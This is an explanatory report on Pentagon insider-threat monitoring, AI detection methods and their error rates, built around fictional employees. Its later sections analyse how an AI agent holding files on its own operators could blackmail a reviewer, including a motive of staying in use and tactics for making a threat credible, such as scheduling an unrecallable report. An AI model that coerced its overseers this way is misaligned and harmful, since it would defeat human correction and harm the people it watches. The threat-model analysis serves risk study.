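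The Navy hub had not reported one case, involving unlawful videotaping and assault, partly because the charges were dismissed. The auditors objected that the criminal threshold makes no exception for dismissed charges. If hubs follow that reading, DITMAC's records will include dismissed charges.

The auditors also recommended that the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, review their past cases and report those that qualified, but both agencies disagreed. The 2024 instruction requires components to report through the department's shared system within set timelines.

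DITMAC first checks that a reported case meets a threshold. It then adds its own analysis and alerts any other component with ties to the person, so an Army hub could learn about a Navy case if Dana also worked on an Army contract. According to DCSA's page *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*, DITMAC recommends ways to reduce the risk, the hub carries them out, and DITMAC follows the case until it is resolved.

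The Behavioral Threat Analysis Center, a team within DITMAC, advises on difficult cases. Its specialists in behavioral science, threat management, cybersecurity, counterintelligence, law enforcement and human resources make recommendations tailored to each case, according to a 2023 DCSA fact sheet. Hubs can also consult the team. It might advise Dana's supervisor to lighten her workload and avoid a confrontation until the custody hearing is over.

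To give that advice, the specialists would have to work out what was putting Dana under strain and how she might react to pressure. Their assessment could help a manager support her, but it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to coerce her.

### The central case system and its successor

Hubs record cases and send them to DITMAC through a case-management system called the DITMAC System of Systems (DSoS). In July 2024, DCSA reported in *U.S. Navy, DITMAC Apply New Counter Insider Threat Capabilities via SITH* that DSoS supported 54 insider-threat hubs and programs, 11 of them civilian, on two classified networks.

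This was awkward because most of the cases are unclassified, as program manager Challenge Gray pointed out in the announcement. So DCSA had introduced an interim system on the unclassified network, the Solution for Insider Threat Hindrance (SITH), starting with 72 users from the Navy and DITMAC. SITH can take in alerts from continuous vetting and lets hubs share closed cases. Dana's arrest and the closed inquiry into her printing could end up in the same system, where staff from another component might be able to see them.

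DCSA intended to keep SITH only until it had built a second version of DSoS. The new version would take in data automatically from more sources, exchange data with other systems, and add tools for analysis and visualization. It would eventually run on the unclassified network and both classified ones. DCSA planned a first usable release by the end of fiscal 2025 (September 2025) and more connections to other systems in fiscal 2026.

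The program has since been renamed the Defense Security Analysis and Threat System (DSATS), according to HigherGov's *Countering Threats Automated Platform*, a summary of the agency's research budget. If the automatic intake works as planned, more of the records would already be in the system when an alert arrived, and an analyst with a case like Dana's would have less to look up by hand.

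## What AI does with the files

DCSA and the insider-threat hubs hold more records than their staff can read, so software has to pick out the ones a person should look at first. It can use fixed rules, anomaly scores or a language model. More sophisticated methods usually require more information about Dana Ruiz's private life.

### Rules, anomaly scores and language models

The Navy hub uses a rule that flags anyone who prints more than 100 pages late in the evening. The software needs only a page count and a time, and an analyst can see why the rule was triggered. But a rule catches only what its writers thought of. This one misses someone who prints 95 pages every night for a month, and it flags Dana for printing late to prepare for a meeting.

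An anomaly score measures how far someone's behavior departs from a normal pattern, so the software must first record a good deal of ordinary behavior. GDIT vice president John Sahlin explained in Defense One's *The Pentagon may need machines to help stop insider threats* that the contractor laid the groundwork for collecting such data during a military exercise in Japan.

In its simplest form, the score is

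z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is today's value, μ is the average of past values, and σ is their standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical day falls from the average. Suppose Dana prints 20 pages on an average evening, with a standard deviation of 15. Her 140-page manual then scores (140 − 20) / 15 = 8, which would be extraordinary. The software can also compare her with her peers. If engineers on her project print 110 pages on average the night before a review, with a standard deviation of 30, the same manual scores (140 − 110) / 30 = 1, and nobody would look twice.

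The choice of comparison can therefore decide whether Dana becomes a suspect. Both comparisons measure how unusual behavior is, not how harmful it is. Comparing employees with their own past records can flag Dana, because she has started leaving early on Thursdays, and miss someone who has copied files home every Friday since joining.

A language model can work from a timeline instead. Software merges a person's logons, emails, file operations and web visits into one chronological list, and the model searches it for signs of a threat. It might find an email from Dana's supervisor that afternoon about the next morning's review and conclude that the printing was harmless. A page count would not explain why she was printing. But the model has to read her messages to find that email, and the same timeline contains her request that a colleague keep quiet about her Thursdays.

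Some proposals extend monitoring to mood and motivation. In a 2025 paper, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests that AI could flag changes in the tone of someone's messages, shifts in what they access and dips in productivity. It also warns employers not to treat every disengaged employee as a threat.

*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared all three methods on 75 login scenarios from a test network. Wazuh, a rule-based security tool, missed 68.6 percent of the anomalous scenarios, and OpenSearch's anomaly detector missed 74.5 percent. The best of three small language models, Llama 3.1 8B, missed 11.8 percent. It raised slightly more false alarms. The published rates work out to two among 24 normal scenarios, compared with one for Wazuh and none for OpenSearch.

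The comparison probably makes the language models look better than they are, because their instructions described each scenario and listed seven behavioral cues to consider. A suspicious login is also much easier to define than a disloyal employee. One of the models, GPT-OSS 20B, gave a usable answer in only five of the 20 borderline cases.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Studies of insider-threat detection usually report the share of real threats that the system flags (the detection rate) and the share of harmless cases that it flags (the false alarm rate). Many of them use the CERT datasets, which are artificial logs from an invented company. The larger of two common versions contains about 80 million activities recorded between January 2010 and June 2011 for 2,000 employees. Of those activities, 10,306 are malicious, and 99 employees carry them out.

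Song and Zheng (2025), in *INSIGHT-LLM*, trained a system on the 2010 activity and tested it on the first half of 2011. The system analyzes the text that employees write and read, its emotional tone, the order of their actions, and their links to other people and resources. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B then combines the results. On the larger dataset, the system had a detection rate of 94.7 percent and a false alarm rate of 5.0 percent. On a smaller version with 1,000 employees, the figures were 96.8 and 4.8 percent.

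When Song and Zheng removed the text of emails and web pages, the false alarm rate on the larger dataset rose to 47.8 percent. Removing the emotional tone raised it only to 6.6 percent. The system depended most on the text, which is also where an employee's secrets are most likely to be.

These results need some caution. Song and Zheng also report a precision (the share of flagged cases that are real threats) of 95.1 percent for the larger dataset. But a 5.0 percent false alarm rate across all 80 million activities would produce almost 4 million false flags and fewer than 10,000 correct ones, so precision would be well under 1 percent. They must have tested on a very different mix of threats and normal activity or calculated precision in some other way. Their F1 scores, a kind of average of precision and detection rate, are also higher than both numbers, which is arithmetically impossible.

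Training a detector requires labeled examples of insider attacks, and most organizations have few of those. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, tried to detect threats without them. Their software splits each employee's timeline into overlapping windows of ten events. One language model gives each window 17 risk scores for things such as after-hours activity, USB use and actions that don't fit the person's job. A second model reads the scores in order and labels each window benign or malicious.

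The best version of the system detected 94.5 percent of the malicious windows in the larger CERT dataset, with a precision of 48.6 percent. Of the 9,571 windows in the test, 4,410 were malicious, so flagging every window would have given a precision of 46.1 percent. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 86 percent of the harmless windows.

The harmless windows were hard cases because they all came from the timelines of the 99 malicious employees, close to the time of their attacks. Alghamdi and colleagues expect the false alarm rate to be lower in a stream of mostly ordinary activity. Another version of the system showed the first model similar windows from the same person's past, which raised the share of harmless windows that the system recognized as harmless from 13 to 33 percent.

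*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) reports a smaller test with general-purpose chat models. The researchers created 385 log messages, four of which showed insider activity, and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o look for threats. Both models caught all four in each of three runs. Claude also flagged 35 to 42 of the 381 harmless messages, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174.

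Four threats are far too few to establish a detection rate, and both models are now old. The control run is more informative. Gelman and colleagues gave each model a file with no threats, and Claude flagged 45 messages and GPT-4o flagged 177. If a hub asked such a model to look for threats in an innocent person's file, the model would probably flag innocent messages.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, simulated an organization with eight malicious insiders. Their basic system confirmed an average of 33.7 false alarms per run. Adding signals about people's intentions and communications improved overall performance but raised false alarms to 49.3. When they then required several kinds of evidence to confirm an alert, false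 alarms fell to 0.2. The system also took longer to confirm real threats, which could give an insider more time to copy files.

### What the CERT data leave out

Researchers use artificial data because real monitoring logs are confidential and full of private information. Experts planted the malicious activity in the CERT datasets by hand, although Song and Zheng describe the datasets as "real-world".

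The attacks in the larger version follow four scripts: a data leak, two kinds of intellectual property theft, and sabotage by an IT worker. Researchers can read these scripts before they design a detector. Alghamdi and colleagues used them to choose their 17 risk scores, although they did not use the labels for individual employees. Good results therefore partly reflect how well a detector matches threats its designers already knew about, and a real insider may do something the scripts don't cover.

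The harmless employees are invented too. In a real workforce, people get divorced, start treatment, look for other jobs and work strange hours before deadlines. If the simulation has too little of this, a detector will raise fewer false alarms in the laboratory than at a Navy office.

Kausar and colleagues found a related problem with email. A classifier they trained on real messages from the energy company Enron did not work well on artificial emails about running facilities until they retrained it on that kind of email. A hub could expect similar trouble with military jargon.

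The data also cover only part of the information available to a hub. CERT includes computer activity but not credit reports, custody cases, polygraph results or clearance questionnaires. None of these studies shows how well AI would find a threat in a combined file like Dana's. About 5 percent of the employees in the larger CERT dataset are malicious, presumably many times the share in the cleared workforce.

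### Why most flagged people would be harmless

The rarity of real threats strongly affects who gets flagged. Suppose software monitors 4,000,000 people, of whom 400 are real threats. It detects 90 percent of the threats and falsely flags 1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any deployed system.

| | Real threats | Harmless people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
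| Flagged | 360 | 39,996 | 40,356 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 3,959,604 | 3,959,644 |
| Total | 400 | 3,999,600 | 4,000,000 |

The software correctly classifies 99 percent of the people it watches. But of the 40,356 people it flags, only 360 (about 0.9 percent) are threats, and the rest have done nothing wrong.

The size of the population is realistic. DCSA's vetting services support more than 4 million federal personnel, according to *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026), testimony to a House committee by the agency's acting director at the time. The number of threats is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the guess were far off. With 4,000 threats instead of 400, about 8 percent of the flagged people would be real threats. The assumed false alarm rate is a fifth of the rate Song and Zheng reported on the larger dataset, although they counted activities and this example counts people.

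The software would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009 percent, or one harmless person in 11,000, for half of the people it flags to be real threats. A second check is more practical. If an independent test with the same error rates were run on everyone the first flagged, it would leave 324 real threats and about 400 harmless people. It would also miss 36 of the threats the first caught. In practice the two tests would not be fully independent, because the same odd week at work could trigger false alarms in both.

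That second check usually uses more information about the person. An analyst spent an afternoon looking into Dana's printing and ended up with her badge records, her arrest and her custody case. At that rate, one analyst would need nearly 90 years to look into 40,356 people. A hub could hire many analysts or have AI gather the records and do the first review.

An AI system that monitors staff for insider threats collects damaging material mostly about people who are no threat. A false alarm means the software was wrong to suspect someone, but the facts found in the follow-up may still be true. An employee wrongly suspected of spying may well be hiding treatment for a drinking problem, and a blackmailer could use that against her.

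Many continuous vetting alerts report an event instead of predicting a threat. An alert about Dana's arrest is correct if the police arrested her. But most people with an arrest or an unpaid bill will not betray secrets, so these files also consist largely of true, embarrassing facts about harmless people.

### AI in clearance decisions

Public evidence about AI in clearance work consists mostly of short official statements. In one of the most direct, from June 2026, Mark Nehmer described AI making "little tiny decisions" before a case goes to a human analyst. According to Defense One, he said he wanted analysts to get a package of evidence that supports exactly the conclusion they would have reached themselves.

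Nehmer did not give examples of these decisions. They could include whether two records concern the same Dana Ruiz, or whether she had already disclosed a debt. None of these would decide a clearance alone, but together they could settle most of a case before the analyst opened it. An analyst can easily check the evidence in the package but would find it harder to notice what the AI left out.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns people, because DCSA vets companies as well. Nehmer estimated that the agency would have to process some 43,000 clearance requests a year after a change in defense purchasing rules. Overbaugh reported about 569,000 Secret and Top Secret investigations of individuals in fiscal 2025. Nehmer's estimate is so much lower that it probably refers to companies.

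In its *Strategic Execution Plan*, published the same month, DCSA (2026) promises that "people will own every trust decision". It plans to give adjudicators "decision-support tooling" and to route cases by risk. It also wants a single vetting record that follows a person throughout the process. The agency aims to have at least ten AI pilots in production, with measurable savings of money or time, by the second quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends in March.

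The promise about people is hard to reconcile with what DCSA already automates. Overbaugh testified in February that the agency was speeding up changes that would let some applicants for public trust jobs get a favorable determination automatically through "specific business rules". Similar rules would grant interim Secret clearances to people still waiting for a full investigation. These rules are compatible with the promise only if a person who approves a rule counts as owning every decision that follows from it.

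An older project had more ambitious plans. Help Net Security's *DCSA selects C3 AI to improve security clearance processing* reports a 2024 announcement by the software company C3 AI that DCSA had chosen its platform for an adjudication application. The application would combine clearance forms with other sources, including decades-old records that computers could not read. C3 AI also expected DCSA to use the platform for continuous evaluation. This was a supplier's announcement of a contract, so it is weak evidence of what adjudicators use two years later.

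*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides and earlier official statements indicating that, in July 2026, the Pentagon was still preparing AI tools to estimate people's trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After reporters raised critics' objections with DCSA, the agency said its current polygraph research does not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices and facial expressions.

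Sternstein points out that DCSA's denial did not address other kinds of model in the slides, which researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in what people say and write. Critics argue that such methods have no scientific basis. A finding of deception in Dana's file would hurt her even if everything she had told the examiner was true.

The Defense Department also planned to use AI to check professors with Pentagon research funding for ties to China, Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*. Experts warned that AI could misunderstand research partnerships and hide real espionage if people did not make the final judgment. The professors are not clearance holders as such, but the staff shortage behind the project would be an equally strong reason to use AI on clearance files.

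*DCSA and MTU students partner to develop AI tool* (Driskell, 2025) describes a tool that students at Michigan Technological University built for DCSA. It scans companies' public documents, extracts details about key personnel, and writes a report on possible foreign influence within two seconds. Users can choose which affiliations and roles it looks for. The tool shows how easily software can turn a set of documents into a report about named people, though it does not handle the files of cleared staff.

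### AI and the insider-threat hubs

By early 2024, the Defense Department already had software that analyzes behavior on its networks. Gurpreet Bhatia, its principal director for cybersecurity, told a conference that all its organizations had some user activity monitoring tools and that some behavior analytics were "already on". According to Defense One, he also complained that a tip is pointless if nobody acts on it. He wanted to integrate the monitoring and the analytics, but he did not describe how the analytics worked.

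DITMAC's director, James Shappell, discussed its plans in a webinar on August 26, 2025, according to INSA's *Coffee & Conversation with James Shappell* (2025). The advertised topics included "AI-driven risk scoring" and sharing data across agencies. MeriTalk's *DCSA Leader Leveraging AI for Early Detection, Intervention* (2025), published three days later, reports what he told the audience.

Shappell wanted to match DITMAC's data to two existing risk assessments, the 21-factor Workplace Assessment of Violence Risk (WAVR-21) and the 18-factor Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18). Both are tools for structured professional judgment, in which a trained assessor works through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence and then forms an overall view instead of simply adding up points.

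To map data to such a tool, DITMAC would have to decide which records bear on each factor. A court record about Dana's custody case might count toward a factor about personal stress, and a threatening chat message toward one about violent intentions. According to MeriTalk, Shappell expected the mapping to reveal gaps in the data and to help staff sort signals so that an analyst gets involved sooner. He also hoped that established research methods would reduce bias.

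There are good reasons to start from a tested list of factors instead of letting a model find its own patterns in old cases. But researchers tested these tools with trained assessors using them. If software fills in the factors from records, that evidence may no longer apply, because an assessor who talks to Dana can learn that the custody dispute is going well, which the records may not show. Empty fields could also cause trouble, because if a form asks about someone's family problems, somebody is likely to look for information to fill in the answer.

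Shappell said DITMAC was working toward all this, with a human analyst still involved. The results would feed into the Defense Security Analysis and Threat System, the planned successor to the hubs' case system. He appeared to be describing software that scores or sorts cases, and he did not mention a language model that would handle them itself.

In *Transforming insider threat detection with generative AI*, the contractor GDIT already advertises generative AI that summarizes data for analysts, along with scoring algorithms it developed from decades of social science research. GDIT notes that the average security file on one employee can be hundreds of pages long, so an analyst with a backlog would understandably want a two-page summary of Dana's. This is marketing material, and GDIT does not name an agency that uses generative AI in this way.

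### From scoring to acting

The table below places these systems on a scale from scoring, through summarizing and searching, to acting with tools as an AI agent does. Fixed rules are not on this scale, although they can have serious effects.

| System | Place on the scale | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| eVetting and automatic interim clearances | Fixed rules | eVetting in use; interim clearances announced in February 2026 |
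| Behavior analytics on defense networks | Probably scoring | In use by early 2024 |
| DITMAC's mapping to WAVR-21 and TRAP-18 | Scoring or sorting | In development in August 2025 |
| Research on deceptive speech | Scoring | Research only; current status unclear |
| C3 AI's adjudication application | Searching, perhaps scoring | Chosen in 2024; current use unconfirmed |
| Student-built tool for corporate documents | Searching and summarizing | Built by May 2025; covers companies |
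| GDIT's summaries of security files | Summarizing | Company's offer; no named user |
| DCSA's "little tiny decisions" | Unclear, from scoring to acting | Described in June 2026 |

Nehmer's description is the hardest to classify because it would fit either a few small matching programs or an agent that searches for the evidence itself. A system can still be an agent if a person makes the final decision.

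DCSA's plan also includes software that continuously scans the agency's workflows for missing documents, overdue reviews and policy violations, and triggers alerts and "remediation tasks". This goes beyond scoring because the software would create work for somebody. But it could be a conventional program, and DCSA presents it as a way to check its own compliance. The plan does not mention AI agents.

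The word "agent" is also confusing in the research. Alghamdi and colleagues compare their system with one in which several language-model "agents" each examine a different kind of log and a supervisor model combines their analyses. Those models exchange text and produce a classification, so for this report's purposes they are closer to a scoring system. In the simulation by Kausar and colleagues, the "agents" are imaginary employees.

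No public source cited here documents a language-model agent working through the files of cleared staff at DCSA, DITMAC or a hub. This doesn't show that none exists, since officials have reasons not to describe the tools of security programs in detail.

Official inventories give only partial information about government AI. The Justice Department, which sells insider-threat monitoring to other agencies, listed 315 AI entries for 2025, of which 188 were in active use, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The department acknowledged that the list was incomplete because it had withheld some information under existing laws and policies, so a monitoring tool could be missing from it.

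Even a complete list of AI uses might not show whether a system could misuse Dana's file. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had yet completed the required impact assessments. An outsider would need to know which records the system can open, whether it can write to anyone, and who sees its output.

Error rates are also missing, so there is no public way to check the assumed 1 percent false alarm rate against a real program. In September 2026, as Jamison reported, contractors were still asking DCSA for basic figures on how it handles continuous vetting alerts. DCSA still plans to put its ten AI pilots into production by the end of March 2027, and the plan does not name any of them.

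## When the AI holds files on its own operators

The Navy analyst who looked into Dana Ruiz's printing, whom we'll call Owen Pratt, also has a clearance file. He and Dana are fictional, but the rules that place him under monitoring are real. They also cover the administrators, engineers and managers who would run an AI agent at his hub.

### Why the operators have files

Department of Defense Instruction 5205.16 covers anyone with authorized access, with no exception for the staff of insider-threat programs, so Owen is an insider in the same sense as Dana.

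He also couldn't do his job without a clearance. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to classify monitoring data at the highest level of the material it came from. An analyst who reads recordings from a Top Secret network would therefore normally need a Top Secret clearance, and so would an administrator who can open the stored files. An engineer who builds an AI tool on an unclassified system with invented data might not need one, but probably would to test the tool on real recordings.

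The same instruction gives each component's insider-threat program "operational control and validation authority" over its monitoring tools. This covers configuration, use and new purchases, and the program must consult the component's chief information officer. The instruction does not mention AI, but an agent that searched monitoring data would plausibly fall under this clause. The office that gathers the files would then also decide what the agent may do and when to replace it.

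The largest files may be on the operators with the most technical power. The task force recommends extra monitoring for privileged users, such as system administrators, because they have access to so much data and so many systems. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), a set of security controls for government computer systems, also aims to reduce the risks these users pose. The extra attention is sensible, since a rogue administrator could do far more damage than Dana. But it means the administrator who can suspend an AI agent's account probably has more of her working day on record than most of her colleagues.

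### One analyst's records

Owen bets on sports and has lost about $30,000. He reported the resulting credit card debt to his security officer but blamed it on home repairs. A creditor has since won a court order, and the payroll office now withholds part of his salary. He told a friend about the betting during a night shift, in a chat on the classified network.

Suppose his hub has an AI agent that looks into alerts and drafts case summaries for him to review. No public source cited here shows that any hub uses one, but DTEX advertises add-on agents for its monitoring software that "continuously investigate, hunt, and summarize risk". It does not name an agency that uses them.

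| Owen's record | System that would hold it | AI that could retrieve it | What it could reveal about his role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance questionnaire | DCSA's vetting databases | A tool that prepares cases for adjudicators; the hub's agent, if the hub can open security files | His employer and job when he filled it in |
| Continuous vetting alert about the debt | DCSA's systems, perhaps the hub's case system | A tool that sorts alerts; the hub's agent | Little |
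| Court-ordered pay deductions | Payroll records | The hub's agent, if it has a payroll feed | Little |
| Chat about the betting | The hub's monitoring data | The hub's agent | Little, but nearby screen images may show him reviewing its drafts |
| Position description | Personnel records | The hub's agent, if it has a personnel feed | That he reviews AI summaries, if the description mentions it |
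| Complaint about him to an inspector general | The inspector general's files | None, unless the inspector general releases it | Possibly a good deal |

The first two columns follow fairly closely from what agencies say they collect. For example, the task force's list of useful personnel records includes payroll garnishments and position descriptions. The other two columns are inferences about tools that may not exist.

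Owen reviews the agent's work but can't replace the agent. His program manager could, after consulting the information chief. The agent might still connect Owen with such a decision. If he writes to his manager that the summaries are full of mistakes and the hub should buy another product, the hub's monitoring software records the message. An agent with access to the monitoring data could find both his complaint and the manager's reply.

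Audit logs could identify other operators. The task force's list of events to log includes changes to an account's access, changes to security settings, and account suspensions. An agent that searches these logs might be able to work out which administrator cut its permissions.

### Existing, retrievable and in view

Saying that an AI system "has files on its operators" can mean that a record exists somewhere in the government, that the AI can retrieve it, or that the AI already has it in its context along with the person's role.

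The complaint about Owen exists, but the agent can't open the inspector general's files. Records also don't always pass between systems that are supposed to share them. Given the reporting gaps that the DoD Inspector General found, an AI tool that searched only DITMAC's cases would miss some incidents. Some damaging information probably exists about a large share of operators because clearance forms ask for it, but we can infer very little about what an AI could do from its existence alone.

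The agent can retrieve the betting chat if its account has permission to search the monitoring data and nobody has excluded the recordings of hub staff, though it might never run that search. Public documents do not show what permissions an AI agent would have. The agent will likely be able to retrieve more records over time, because the task force urges hubs to get regular electronic access to other offices' databases and advises that "the more automation the better".

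A language model works from its context, the text supplied by its instructions, searches and incoming messages for the current task. To use Owen's betting against him as its reviewer, the model would need its context to include both the chat and the fact that he reviews its work. An ordinary investigation could supply both.

One night Owen covers for a sick colleague and opens the files of 60 people. This triggers an alert, so the agent collects his recordings from that shift and looks up his position description. The description shows that opening other people's files is his job, and the agent correctly recommends closing the alert. But the recordings include his chat about the betting, and the position description identifies him as the reviewer of the agent's summaries.

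The agent needed to know his job to avoid a false alarm. It did not search for a weakness, and nobody planted the secret. The task force recommends using job titles, supervisors and other personnel data to avoid such alarms. Knowing the job may matter more for hub analysts than for most people, because reading strangers' records at midnight would look suspicious in almost any other job.

Both facts would normally disappear from the model's context when the task ended. But if the agent wrote them into the case notes, a later search could retrieve them together.

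Masking people's identities could make this less likely. DTEX says its software replaces usernames, email addresses, domain names and device names with tokens, so an agent might see the betting chat without Owen's name attached. This would not help much if his friend used his name in the chat. The government also requires agencies to be able to attribute monitoring data to a specific user, so there must be a way to recover the name.

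If a hub gave an agent the same access as an analyst, the agent would fairly predictably end up seeing an operator's damaging record together with that operator's role. It is unknown whether any hub has done this.

### Commanders and senior officials

Owen can reject a summary, but he has limited influence over what happens to the person it describes. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Counter-Insider Threat Program Management* (2024), the hub recommends ways to reduce a risk, and commanders decide whether to follow them. The hub does not take disciplinary action or make clearance decisions. If an AI agent were trying to bring about a particular outcome in a case, the commander would matter more than the analyst.

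An agent that drafted these recommendations might well know who the commander was, because somebody has to send the recommendation to the right person. It would know the commander's role from the start, unlike in Owen's case, where the alert brought up his private life first and his job explained the activity.

There are also records about the commander. The Air Force instruction covers all the department's uniformed members and civilian employees, regardless of rank. It notes the department's authority to collect and analyze personal, health and police information relevant to insider threats. Defense hubs can also draw on command climate assessments, which may contain subordinates' complaints about the commander a hub advises.

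However, an agent would have less reason to open a commander's file than Owen's. The task force tells agencies that their programs should look for anomalous behavior rather than target individuals, and a commander who receives a recommendation has done nothing anomalous. The agent would probably have to run a search its task did not call for. An audit log might record the search, but somebody would have to notice the entry.

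More senior officials could make decisions about the agent itself. At the Air Force, the Administrative Assistant to the Secretary is the senior official for the insider-threat program. This official requests the program's resources and works with the chief information officer and the intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and Space Force to oversee the configuration, use and purchase of monitoring tools. These officials could end an AI project without having used the tool. An agent might have no information about the decision unless it could read messages about it or someone included it in the agent's instructions.

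### Files on security staff

A recent criminal case shows how hard it can be to investigate someone who works inside the monitoring system. Nathan Laatsch, who held a Top Secret clearance, was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025) reports that Laatsch's work included enabling the monitoring of DIA users, including employees under secret internal investigation.

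Prosecutors say the FBI began its operation in March 2025 after a tip that someone had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government (Department of Justice, *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information to Foreign Government*). An FBI agent posed as an official of that government. Laatsch copied classified documents by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his clothing, so at that stage there was no print job or download to trigger an alert. The FBI arrested him on May 29, 2025. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, and a judge will sentence him on January 27, 2027 (ALXnow, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

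On May 10, 2025, Laatsch assured the undercover agent that DIA could not easily open a case on him without his knowledge. ClearanceJobs quotes him as saying "my permissions to see that would need to be changed and I'd notice". If he was right, hiding a case from him would have warned him. He may have exaggerated to reassure someone he took for a foreign official. He did not notice that the FBI was already investigating him.

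Cameras at DIA also recorded him folding notes and stuffing them into his socks. ClearanceJobs points out that it isn't clear whether the cameras were already there or investigators installed them to watch him.

Some agencies have ways to monitor people like Laatsch. The task force describes several programs in which supervisors, peers or third-party staff review monitoring analysts' work, a practice it calls "Watch the Watchers". Other programs store recordings on a private part of the network, or keep some independence from the IT department so they can investigate its administrators. The task force also advises hubs not to share their detection logic with IT staff, even though those staff install the software.

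Under a need-to-know rule like the one in the Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024), Owen should not read his own case, because his job doesn't require it. But we can't tell from the rule whether the software would stop him.

Agencies also need reviewers from outside the insider-threat program to check whether hubs follow the rules, as the task force recommends. Some agencies arrange to review each other. At the Energy Department, the senior official responsible for the program decides how often these reviews happen and how thorough they are, which gives that official a lot of control over scrutiny of the program.

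A report about Owen could also end up in his own office. Instruction 5205.16 directs components to send signs of an insider threat to the person's parent hub, and Owen works there. The internal website where employees report colleagues creates a similar problem, since the national standards require it to hide reports from anyone outside the insider-threat program. A worried colleague could instead use the department-wide hotline, which the instruction assigns to DCSA. If there are signs that someone is passing classified information to a foreign power, the agency must tell the FBI immediately.

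DCSA adjudicates most national security cases, so the person who decides on Owen's clearance would probably work outside the Navy hub. A DCSA adjudicator's own case is harder, because her employer may both hold her file and decide the case. Instruction 5205.16 leaves personnel vetting to other rules and doesn't settle who should decide cases like hers.

The instruction also contains no specific rule about hub employees' own files. Components can add stricter standards, so Owen might still be barred from opening his case. Outsiders may be unable to learn how closely a particular hub watches its analysts, because the task force advises agencies to classify their monitoring plans.

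Most of these safeguards were written for human staff. A hub could hide Owen's case from him and his colleagues but forget that its AI agent still has permission to search the case system. If an administrator then removed that permission, an agent that could read the audit log might notice, much as Laatsch expected to notice a change to his own access.

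## When a compromising file becomes leverage

The AI agent in Owen Pratt's hub has read his chat about the betting and knows that he reviews its work. The file becomes leverage only if the agent can change one of Owen's decisions by threatening to disclose or act on what it knows.

### Five conditions

For that to happen, five things would have to be true:

1. The agent has the damaging information in view.
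2. It knows that the person can affect something it is pursuing.
3. It has a reason to interfere with the person's decision.
4. It has a channel to the person, or to an audience whose reaction the person fears.
5. It can make a threat that the person believes.

In Owen's case, one ordinary alert could show the agent both his secret and that he can reject its summaries. It is much harder to say whether an agent would have a reason to interfere. The reason could be a goal of staying in use, which researchers have tested in simulations, or a more ordinary one. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of alerts might treat a reviewer who keeps sending cases back as an obstacle.

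Owen reads the agent's drafts, so it could threaten him in one of them without needing an email account. To carry out a threat of disclosure, though, it would have to reach someone else, such as his manager or his family.

The five conditions are probably not independent. An agent with access to a hub's email could find a person's secret there, read about a plan to replace the agent, and write to the person behind the plan. Multiplying separate estimates of the five conditions would therefore probably understate how often they all hold together. If each held in half of all deployments, for example, multiplying would give about 3 percent.

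### When a person would give in

Suppose the agent tells Owen that it will report his betting to the security office unless he approves a summary he would otherwise reject. The betting might come out whatever he does, since the agent could break its word or a colleague could find the chat. So Owen has to consider how much refusing raises the chance of disclosure:

q = (chance of disclosure if he refuses) − (chance of disclosure if he gives in)

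Let H be the harm he would suffer from disclosure, and C the cost of giving in, including his bad conscience and the risk that someone finds out. Refusing exposes him to an extra q × H of harm on average, while giving in costs him C. He gives in if

q × H > C

Suppose Owen thinks disclosure is 60 percent likely if he refuses and 10 percent likely if he gives in, so q is 0.5. If H is 100 and C is 20 on the same scale, refusing adds 50 to his expected loss and giving in adds 20, so the threat works. If his employer already knows about the betting and H falls to 20, refusing adds only 10, and he turns the agent down.

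Real people don't calculate like this. Some would refuse out of anger, and others would panic. The inequality still shows that a terrible secret is not enough to give the agent leverage. If a routine check will turn up the betting next month anyway, q is close to zero and Owen gains almost nothing by giving in. The same is true if he expects the agent to keep making demands and report him in the end.

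The size of the demand matters too. With q at 0.5, a demand that leaves Owen 20 worse off works only if H is above 40, but one that leaves him 5 worse off works if H is above 10. An agent that demanded only that he approve a single doubtful summary could succeed with a fairly mild secret.

### Believing the threat

Owen also has to believe that the agent would carry out its threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) described coercion as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He pointed out that threats are usually somewhat implausible because the threatener loses something by carrying them out. If an AI agent reported Owen, it could no longer use the secret against him, and people would probably ask how it had come to threaten him.

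Ellsberg listed four ways around this difficulty. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they would forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational choice would be, or appear irrational. An agent with a messaging tool might bind itself by scheduling a report it could not recall. It has little to forfeit. But it might seem unpredictable without trying, because Owen cannot reliably predict what a language model will do next.

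An agent that expects the hub to replace it tomorrow also has less to lose by carrying out a threat. But Owen could try to stall until the chat dropped out of the model's context, though this wouldn't help if the agent had already scheduled a message or saved the secret in the case notes.

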